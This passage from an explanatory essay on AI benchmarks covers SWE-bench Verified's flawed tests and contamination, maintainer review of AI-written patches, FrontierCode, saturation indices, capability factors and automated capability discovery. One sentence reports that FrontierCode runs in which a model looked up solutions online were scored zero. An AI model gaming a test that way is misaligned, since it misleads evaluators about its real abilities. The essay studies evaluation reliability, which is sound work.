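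Such a rise doesn't have to come entirely from better models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI made major upgrades to its scaffold and test environment for this benchmark in February 2026, and that key models scored significantly higher when retested.

In the same month OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. Its reasons were faulty tests and contamination.

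To find faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if the model named its function anything else. For another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description covered only one.

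These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The slowdown OpenAI had noticed could therefore be largely due to the test. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The first evidence of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting, `edit_only`, that was not clear from the problem description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

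OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to reproduce what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

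Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is and contamination makes it look better, so we can't tell whether 80.9% was too high or too low. OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led the rankings on it for most of its history. But OpenAI was also criticising its own work, and anyone can check its examples because the problems are public.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The top score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well, and withdrew the recommendation. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient.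 Human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that would accept an incomplete repair.

### Would the maintainer merge it?

Even a fair set of tests can overstate how much useful work a model does. The people who maintain an open-source project also reject changes that are hard to read or don't fit the rest of the code. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

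Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' results by this figure, which turns an acceptance rate of 34% into 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the bug.

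METR doesn't treat these results as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. Even so, anyone who takes a test score of 60% to mean that the model can handle 60% of their fault reports is mistaken.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, by Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition (June 2026), presents a benchmark motivated partly by METR's finding. FrontierCode measures whether a code change is good enough for a maintainer to merge, which means accept into the project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, along with the marking criteria. A change scores zero if it fails any of the criteria classed as blockers, which it must satisfy to be acceptable at all. Otherwise, it gets a weighted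 mark for correctness, style and other qualities.

In one task, the model has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines of these warnings would still go to the old place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

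FrontierCode also deals with the `get_annotation` problem. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the solution uses, so a correct repair doesn't fail for using different names.

Cognition released a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1, and it has more criteria for things a careful programmer would do unprompted, such as fixing the same fault wherever it occurs. The table shows five of the eight models in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

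| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

The eight models scored within 11 points of each other on the old version, but their scores span 28 points on the new one. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

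The share of its changes that maintainers would merge may differ from 49.1%. A change that passes every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share that passed them all must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but software applies them, so a real maintainer might decide differently.

Cognition has a conflict of interest, because it sells coding agents and scores its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. The results don't suggest that SWE-2 benefited, since it fell from third to sixth among the eight. They also don't suggest that Cognition had trained it narrowly for the old version. SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training, and if that training had been narrow, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on new tasks. The lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0.

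### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, they call it stagnation, and better models may spread them out again.

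Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions. $S$ is 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. An $S$ of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. If the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth best scores 92%, $SE$ is 7.8 points, $R$ is 0.39 and $S$ is 0.86.

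By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks, nearly half, were saturated. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age was still one of the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on the $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula, which counts 400 questions as if they were 20. Akhtar and colleagues use it to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With $n$ in its place, as in the usual formula for a standard error, $S$ in the example drops from 0.86 to 0.05, and the benchmark no longer counts as saturated. When they tried this on the real data, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category (there are five).

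The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If five models all scored about 30%, a benchmark would therefore look saturated, even though it would count as stagnant under the definition.

Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, while hiding the test data made no clear difference. The first result is plausible but uncertain, because benchmarks built in different ways also differed a lot in age. Akhtar and colleagues also list BIG-Bench Hard among the expert-made benchmarks that remain unsaturated, although Kazemi and colleagues had reported scores above 90% on it by early 2025. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many of the public leaderboards they relied on are out of date.

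The evidence about private data is even weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping data private halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and a difference of one could easily be chance.

Keeping a benchmark secret may still be worthwhile because it helps prevent contamination, which is a different problem from saturation. A model can saturate a secret benchmark by mastering the skill it tests. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to avoid contamination. For version 1.1, it also gave a zero to runs in which a model looked up the solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

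### Faster tests and private tests

New benchmarks can now appear quickly. Cognition, for example, replaced the first FrontierCode in less than five months. AI models also help check benchmarks. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, software agents ran the tests, inspected the code and studied failed attempts. OpenAI thinks flaws are easier to find now than they were even recently.

Good benchmark tasks still take a lot of human work. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers have a much clearer way to raise scores than anyone has to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

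Much of this work also goes into replacing outdated tests of the same ability. FrontierCode measures software repair better than SWE-bench Verified did, which narrows a validity gap. It adds much less to coverage, because coding was already among the subjects with the most benchmarks. In the invented example, a new coding benchmark that replaces a saturated one would leave the number of tested abilities at 80.

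Private tests can narrow the gap for developers by making it less likely that a new ability will surprise them. OpenAI tries its models on open research problems during development, and it has called for more privately written benchmarks, which are less likely to leak into training data. Such tests narrow the gap for the public only if the developer publishes the results.

None of these studies counts abilities and tests at two dates, so they don't show whether the gap as a whole is growing. The study of merged changes follows one validity gap over time. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' scores on the automatic tests rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence that the gap was widening. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points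 (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the trend may not hold for 2026 models.

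## Do benchmark scores, taken together, predict what has not been tested?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. If this pattern extends to abilities nobody has tested, a few good tests could stand in for many, and it would matter less that new benchmarks mostly cover old subjects.

### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on one benchmark is typically nearly as good a guide to its rank in a different category as to its rank in the same category.

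Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may agree less. Some pairs of benchmarks also shared very few models, with a minimum of five.

Epoch AI uses the agreement to combine about 40 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the calculation. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

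$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4.

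| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $\sigma(-1.6) \approx 17\%$ | $\sigma(2.6) \approx 93\%$ |
| 3 | $\sigma(-5.6) \approx 0.4\%$ | $\sigma(-1.4) \approx 20\%$ |

GPT-5 gets close to the maximum score on the easier benchmark, while GPT-4 and weaker models all score about the same on the harder one. The index can still compare models released years apart because it uses the results of models tested on both benchmarks to link the two.

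Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks and, from the scores alone, computed the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The public index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The formula fits well, accounting for 81% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it was fitted to those same scores, so the 81% measures how well one number summarises known results, not how well it predicts new ones.

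A better check uses METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between their combined capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining many tests helped predict a result outside the set, though the time horizon is also based on tasks somebody chose.

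Researchers can also use principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation between models a single factor explains. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captures about half, and every benchmark has a positive weight. Two earlier studies, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found shares of 65.6% for 591 open models and about 80% for 77 models on seven benchmarks. The share depends on which models and benchmarks a study includes.

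### Rankings and scores

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models, drawing on the history of image recognition. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A model's accuracy often changed between sets of photographs, even similar ones, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Researchers later built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

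Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Developers now choose their own training data, so a weaker model may have had more training for a particular test. When a benchmark combines tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

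One possible fix is to give every model the same practice before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the training questions and then tested it on the other questions. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

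Without the extra training, $\tau$ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. With it, $\tau$ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. For the two maths benchmarks, $\tau$ was only slightly above average without the extra training (0.55) but reached 0.84 with it. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after the extra training.

This is good evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about what a released model can do, because the method measures how good a model could become with training. The method also needs at least 1,000 training questions for each task, so someone must already have thought of the task. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

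### What benchmarks can answer

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mostly concerns trends and comparisons, such as how far open models lag behind closed ones and whether AI can do whole jobs. A combined index suits some of these questions well. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability of the best models grew by about 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and about 0.69 a year afterwards, a change that no single benchmark lasted long enough to show clearly.

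The acceleration is uncertain, though, because the same method detected one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, so the change in 2024 could be an artefact of measurement.

Epoch AI's list also includes the question of why scores on different benchmarks correlate at all. The answer matters for untested abilities, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities:

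- **Deep.** A single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. When a developer improves it, the model gets better at everything, including things nobody tests.
- **Contingent.** Models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores rise together, but an ability that no developer works on may not improve.

Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, because developers work on the subjects that benchmarks test. A better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual task, absent from the training data, follow the common factor. Outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, but Epoch AI has tried something close to this with puzzles from a game it keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles, although probably no developer trained for that game. This favours the deep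 explanation, at least for puzzles.

Some evidence suggests that strength in one area doesn't always predict strength in another. After the common factor, the next-largest pattern in Epoch AI's data separates models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. The five models highest on this pattern were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits evidently didn't spread equally to everything else. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence.

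### Abilities that correlations miss

Even a strong common factor describes only how models differ from one another. The correlations will hardly show an ability that all of the models share or that only one has.

Take 100 models, and suppose that all of them can name the author of a short text. On a test of this ability, every model would get the same mark, so the marks couldn't correlate with anything. Now suppose that only one model can do it, and that this model is two standard deviations above average on the common factor. The correlation between having the ability and the common factor is

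$$r = \frac{0.01 \times 2}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.20$$

The factor would explain only about 4% of the variation in this ability ($0.20^2$), even though one of the best models has it. If the model with the ability were average overall, the correlation would be zero.

Two of the abilities users discovered did not follow the common factor in benchmark scores. In users' tests, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess better than models that were stronger overall, and o3 was better than such models at identifying where photographs were taken. Predictions based on general benchmark scores would have ranked the models in the wrong order for both abilities.

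Such a study also measures correlations only between existing tests. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks on which current models differ, because a test that all models pass, or all fail, can't rank them. Abilities that nobody thought to test may correlate less with the common factor than tested abilities do.

A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. If one model scores 90% on coding and 50% on understanding images, and another scores the reverse, both average 70%. Ho and colleagues found such differences in real models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the photo-location test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

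Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. It now also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show that a model is stronger in some fields than in others, but only for fields that already have several benchmarks.

### Factors compared with scaling laws

A common factor may also largely reflect the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, analyzes the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and a model's number of parameters accounted for nearly half of the variation in that factor. The tasks were still correlated after Kearns removed the effect of size, though the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

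Social scientists usually analyse such scores with a factor model,

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is a shorter list of underlying capabilities, $L$ contains the weight of each capability in each task, and $e$ is error particular to a task, such as trouble with its answer format. This approach ignores the size of the model. Computer scientists have instead used observational scaling laws, which relate capabilities to the computing used in training. They extract the capabilities by principal component analysis, which has no separate term for error. Kearns combined the two approaches by letting size influence $f$ while keeping $e$.

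To see how well each method predicts a new task, Kearns repeated this procedure for all 19:

1. Leave out one task and estimate every model's capabilities from the other 18.
2. Use the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how it depends on those capabilities.
3. Predict the highest 20% of scores.

The table gives the mean squared error on a transformed scale, so the numbers are useful only for comparison. "Penguins in a table" contains questions about facts in a small table, and "Temporal sequences" contains questions about when a person could have done something.

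| Method | Average of 19 tasks | Penguins in a table | Temporal sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 1.11 | 25.29 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.09 | 10.09 |
| Kearns's combined model | 1.16 | 0.08 | 5.88 |

Scores on other tasks were clearly more useful than size alone. The combined model's advantage over the scaling law was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the difference between their averages came from the "Temporal sequences" task.

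For untested abilities, the variation in error between tasks matters more than the average error. The combined model's error was about 70 times as large on "Temporal sequences" as on "Penguins in a table", although both come from the same suite. Kearns also had thousands of scores on each omitted task to learn how it related to the others, but someone predicting a completely untested ability has no such scores.

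The 4,395 models are not all independent evidence either. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut its sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

### Predicting answers from the demands of a task

Factors found in this way can change when researchers add new models. One study found three factors in language models, while another found only one (*ADELE technical blog*). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the scales in advance.

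They wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a question that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel.

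A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. On knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. The estimate uses only that model's own answers, so it doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study. Each model gets a profile of abilities on different scales instead of a single number. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning, it will probably fail a question that requires level 4, however high its ability in natural science.

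For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer was to guess. They measured the program's accuracy by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A program that guessed at random would score 50%.

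| Questions the program had to predict | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 81% |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of its training | 75% |

A model's average benchmark score would do no better than 50% here, because it gives every question the same chance of success. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new ones. It also took 300 hours of graphics processor time for each model tested, while the program based on ratings took four seconds once the ratings existed.

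This is the best evidence here that test results can predict performance on a new kind of task. Unlike Kearns's method, this one needs no scores on that task, only a rating of each question. But its accuracy declined as the questions became less familiar, most of all for reasoning models, where it fell by 5 to 11 percentage points on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge those models. The frontier models of 2026 are much stronger, so they would probably need even harder questions.

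The new benchmarks also resembled those the program had already seen. They contained text questions with known answers, drawn from the same research literature. Performance on chess presented as a game record would be harder to predict, because changing the format changes the result without making the best move harder to find. The ratings describe the task but leave out most of what a tester can change about the setup, so an ability that appears only with an unusual prompt could still come as a surprise.

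### A discipline of measurement

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that testing for general ability is the wrong aim. They propose a separate discipline, model metrology, whose members would build tests and judge those tests by how well they predict performance in use. Early astronomers and biologists made their own telescopes and microscopes until specialists took over, but AI researchers still build both the models and the tests.

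Saxon and colleagues want tests with three properties. A test should be constrained to a concrete task whose limits an expert can describe. It should be dynamic, producing new cases each time so that models can't memorise them. It should also be "plug-and-play", meaning a customer can easily run it with their own model and rules.

Saxon and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer, for which a Canadian court held the airline liable. They presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, and they doubt that any general benchmark could have predicted this failure. An airline could instead write down its rules and have a second language model play difficult customers, such as a child pulling a prank or a panicked stranded traveller. Software would check each of the chatbot's replies against the rules.

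Checking the replies may be harder than this suggests, because a chatbot can promise a discount in many different words. The proposal also addresses validity more than coverage. The airline would learn whether the chatbot follows its refund rules, but not whether it can play chess or identify a customer from their writing style.

Since 2024, researchers have worked on several parts of this programme. The general scales appeared in Nature in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, and *Scales++ (2025)* uses them to choose small sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to separate real differences in ranking from measurement noise. Cognition's FrontierCode has the constrained tasks that Saxon and colleagues asked for, but the tasks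 are fixed and private, so customers can't substitute their own.

METR came closest to checking whether benchmark scores predict performance in use when it asked maintainers to review code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Bean and colleagues found that such checks are still uncommon.

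## Can unknown abilities be searched for systematically?

Ratings of what a task demands can help predict how a model will do on it, but someone still has to come up with the task. Researchers have begun using language models to write tasks, which can produce thousands of them for a few hundred dollars.

### A model that writes the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a program in which one language model, the "scientist", writes tasks for another, the "subject". One model can play both parts. The program keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. It then repeats four steps:

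1. Show the scientist some tasks from the archive and ask for a new family of tasks that might reveal a surprising ability or failure. The scientist writes two tasks, their instructions and a scoring rule, all as Python code.
2. Try the tasks on the subject and give the scientist the results, so that it can fix errors and adjust the difficulty.
3. Find the five most similar families in the archive and ask a model whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, discard it.
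4. Have the subject attempt the tasks five times, reasoning step by step. Record a success if it passes at least 60% of the time, and add the family to the archive.

If a task has a single right answer, ordinary code can mark the reply. For stories, riddles and other open-ended tasks, the code uses GPT-4o as the judge.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. In total, 1,330 task families passed the novelty check, and software sorted them into 25 groups, from logic puzzles to contract drafting. By automatic scoring, GPT-4o succeeded at every family in the legal group but at only 55% of those in advanced maths, its weakest group. The run cost $450, or about 10 cents per round and 34 cents for each new family.

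People who had used chatbots before then reviewed the tasks, and judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The researchers measured how well the automatic marks matched the reviewers' marks with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of automatic passes that people also passed, and $R$ is the share of people's passes that the automatic marking also passed. F1 was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

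The automatic marks agreed less well with the reviewers' marks on the hardest tasks. As difficulty rose, the success rate fell steeply according to the reviewers but hardly changed according to the automatic marks. So the automatic marks are least reliable where an unexpected success would be most interesting. The reviewers may have made mistakes too, since they had at most two minutes per task.

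In one surprising failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12.

Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's success on a logic puzzle about five neighbours and their houses, drinks and pets. They describe it as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. However, the version in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the zebra puzzle that the magazine Life International published in 1962. Many websites give the solution, so GPT-4o may have remembered it.

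Some of the other examples are doubtful because the answer may be paired with the wrong task. In a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the task in one listed success is to write a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but the answer is about Ithkuil, another invented language. Each family contains two tasks, so the most likely explanation is that the answer belongs to the other one. The same mistake could explain a listed failure in which GPT-4o had to build a cipher from colour words and used ten animals instead. If so, that example isn't evidence about GPT-4o's abilities.

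Picking out the important results was hard to automate. Reviewers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, too many for that label to be a useful filter. A model used to predict people's surprise flagged some trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking. In the end, Lu and colleagues chose the examples by hand.

The design also could not have found most of what users have discovered. Every task is a single exchange of text, so the search could not have shown o3 a photograph. The scientist has no internet access, so it could not have fetched an obscure writer's work and asked who wrote it. The setup capped replies at 1,000 tokens, far too few for the proof that took GPT-5.4 Pro 80 minutes to find. The scientist could have written out the record of a chess game, but the subject would have received it inside an ordinary chat prompt, the format in which GPT-4 played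 badly.

### Estimating what is still unseen

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still passing the novelty check. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not found all of the model's abilities. One might also try to estimate how many remain, as ecologists do with undiscovered species.

Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies at random, and five species appear only once in the catch. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines this estimate as the share of the sample that appears exactly once, which here is 5/100, or 5%. The reasoning is that if we treat each butterfly in turn as the last one caught, its species would have been new in five cases out of 100.

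A related formula estimates how many new species a longer search would find. If $n_s$ is the number of species that appeared exactly $s$ times, and the new search is $t$ times as long as the first, the expected number is

$$U(t) = t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$$

For another 100 butterflies, $t = 1$ and the estimate is $5 - 3 + 2 = 4$ new species. This leaves out the common species, which provide little information about unseen ones. When $t$ is greater than 1, the later terms can become enormous, so statisticians use a smoothed version of the estimate that shrinks them.

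Linguists use the same methods for vocabulary, where the number of possible words is also large compared with the sample. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the Good–Turing rule works best for rare items and does worse than simple counting for common ones.

If GPT-4o's proposals were like butterflies, the 20% would mean that a fifth of what the scientist proposes belongs to families not yet found. Even then, we wouldn't know how many such families there are, because that fifth could be spread across a hundred families or a million.

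But the proposals are not random draws, because the program shows the scientist earlier tasks and asks for something different. This keeps the share of new finds high even if few remain, so an estimate based on that share can be too high. It can also be too low, because no formula based on the proposals can count tasks that the scientist can't come up with or write a scoring rule for.

The results of all three long runs, each with 5,000 rounds, show how much the count depends on the scientist.

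| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker subject hardly changed the number of families, but keeping GPT-4o as the subject and replacing the scientist with Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed more unusual mixtures, such as quantum-inspired biology, and more of them passed the novelty check, which GPT-4o carried out in every run. Lu and colleagues also found that three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles covered much the same areas, which they call a stable "capability signature". This stability could just as well come from the scientist as from the subject.

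The butterfly method works better when a model answers the same question many times. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models 30,000 times each to list 20 mathematical theorems. The researchers checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and used the smoothed formula to estimate how many more theorems each model could name. The table shows the results for four of the models.

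| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the pattern of rare names in its answers suggests that it had more left to name. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate even when the hidden part was three times as long as the visible part, but the totals in the table rely on a search 100 times as long.

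The totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge. The estimated number of theorems is higher for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters than for GPT-4o, and over six times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because the small model's answers vary more. Clearer instructions and longer lists also raised the estimates, which would not happen if the estimates already covered all of a model's knowledge. Li and colleagues add that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. Abilities are also much harder to count than theorems, and they say their method needs items that are easy to count and check.

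### Human testers and public votes

People can bring things to a search that a scientist model lacks, such as unpublished writing, holiday photographs and an expert's sense of what would be remarkable. The Microsoft researchers who explored an early GPT-4 worked this way. The weakness of a small team is that it can try relatively few prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 would reveal an ability, and that 50 testers each try 200 prompts. The chance that any of them finds it is

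$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

If one in 100,000 prompts reveals an ability, testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 9.5% chance of finding it. If a million users then try one prompt each, about ten of them should find it. Skilled testers choose their prompts deliberately, so their chance should be higher than 9.5% for the kinds of ability they suspect. For other kinds, it is hard for testers to match the much larger number of users.

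In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena, a website that collects prompts from a large number of people. A visitor types anything they like, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Its formula has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, so a language model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

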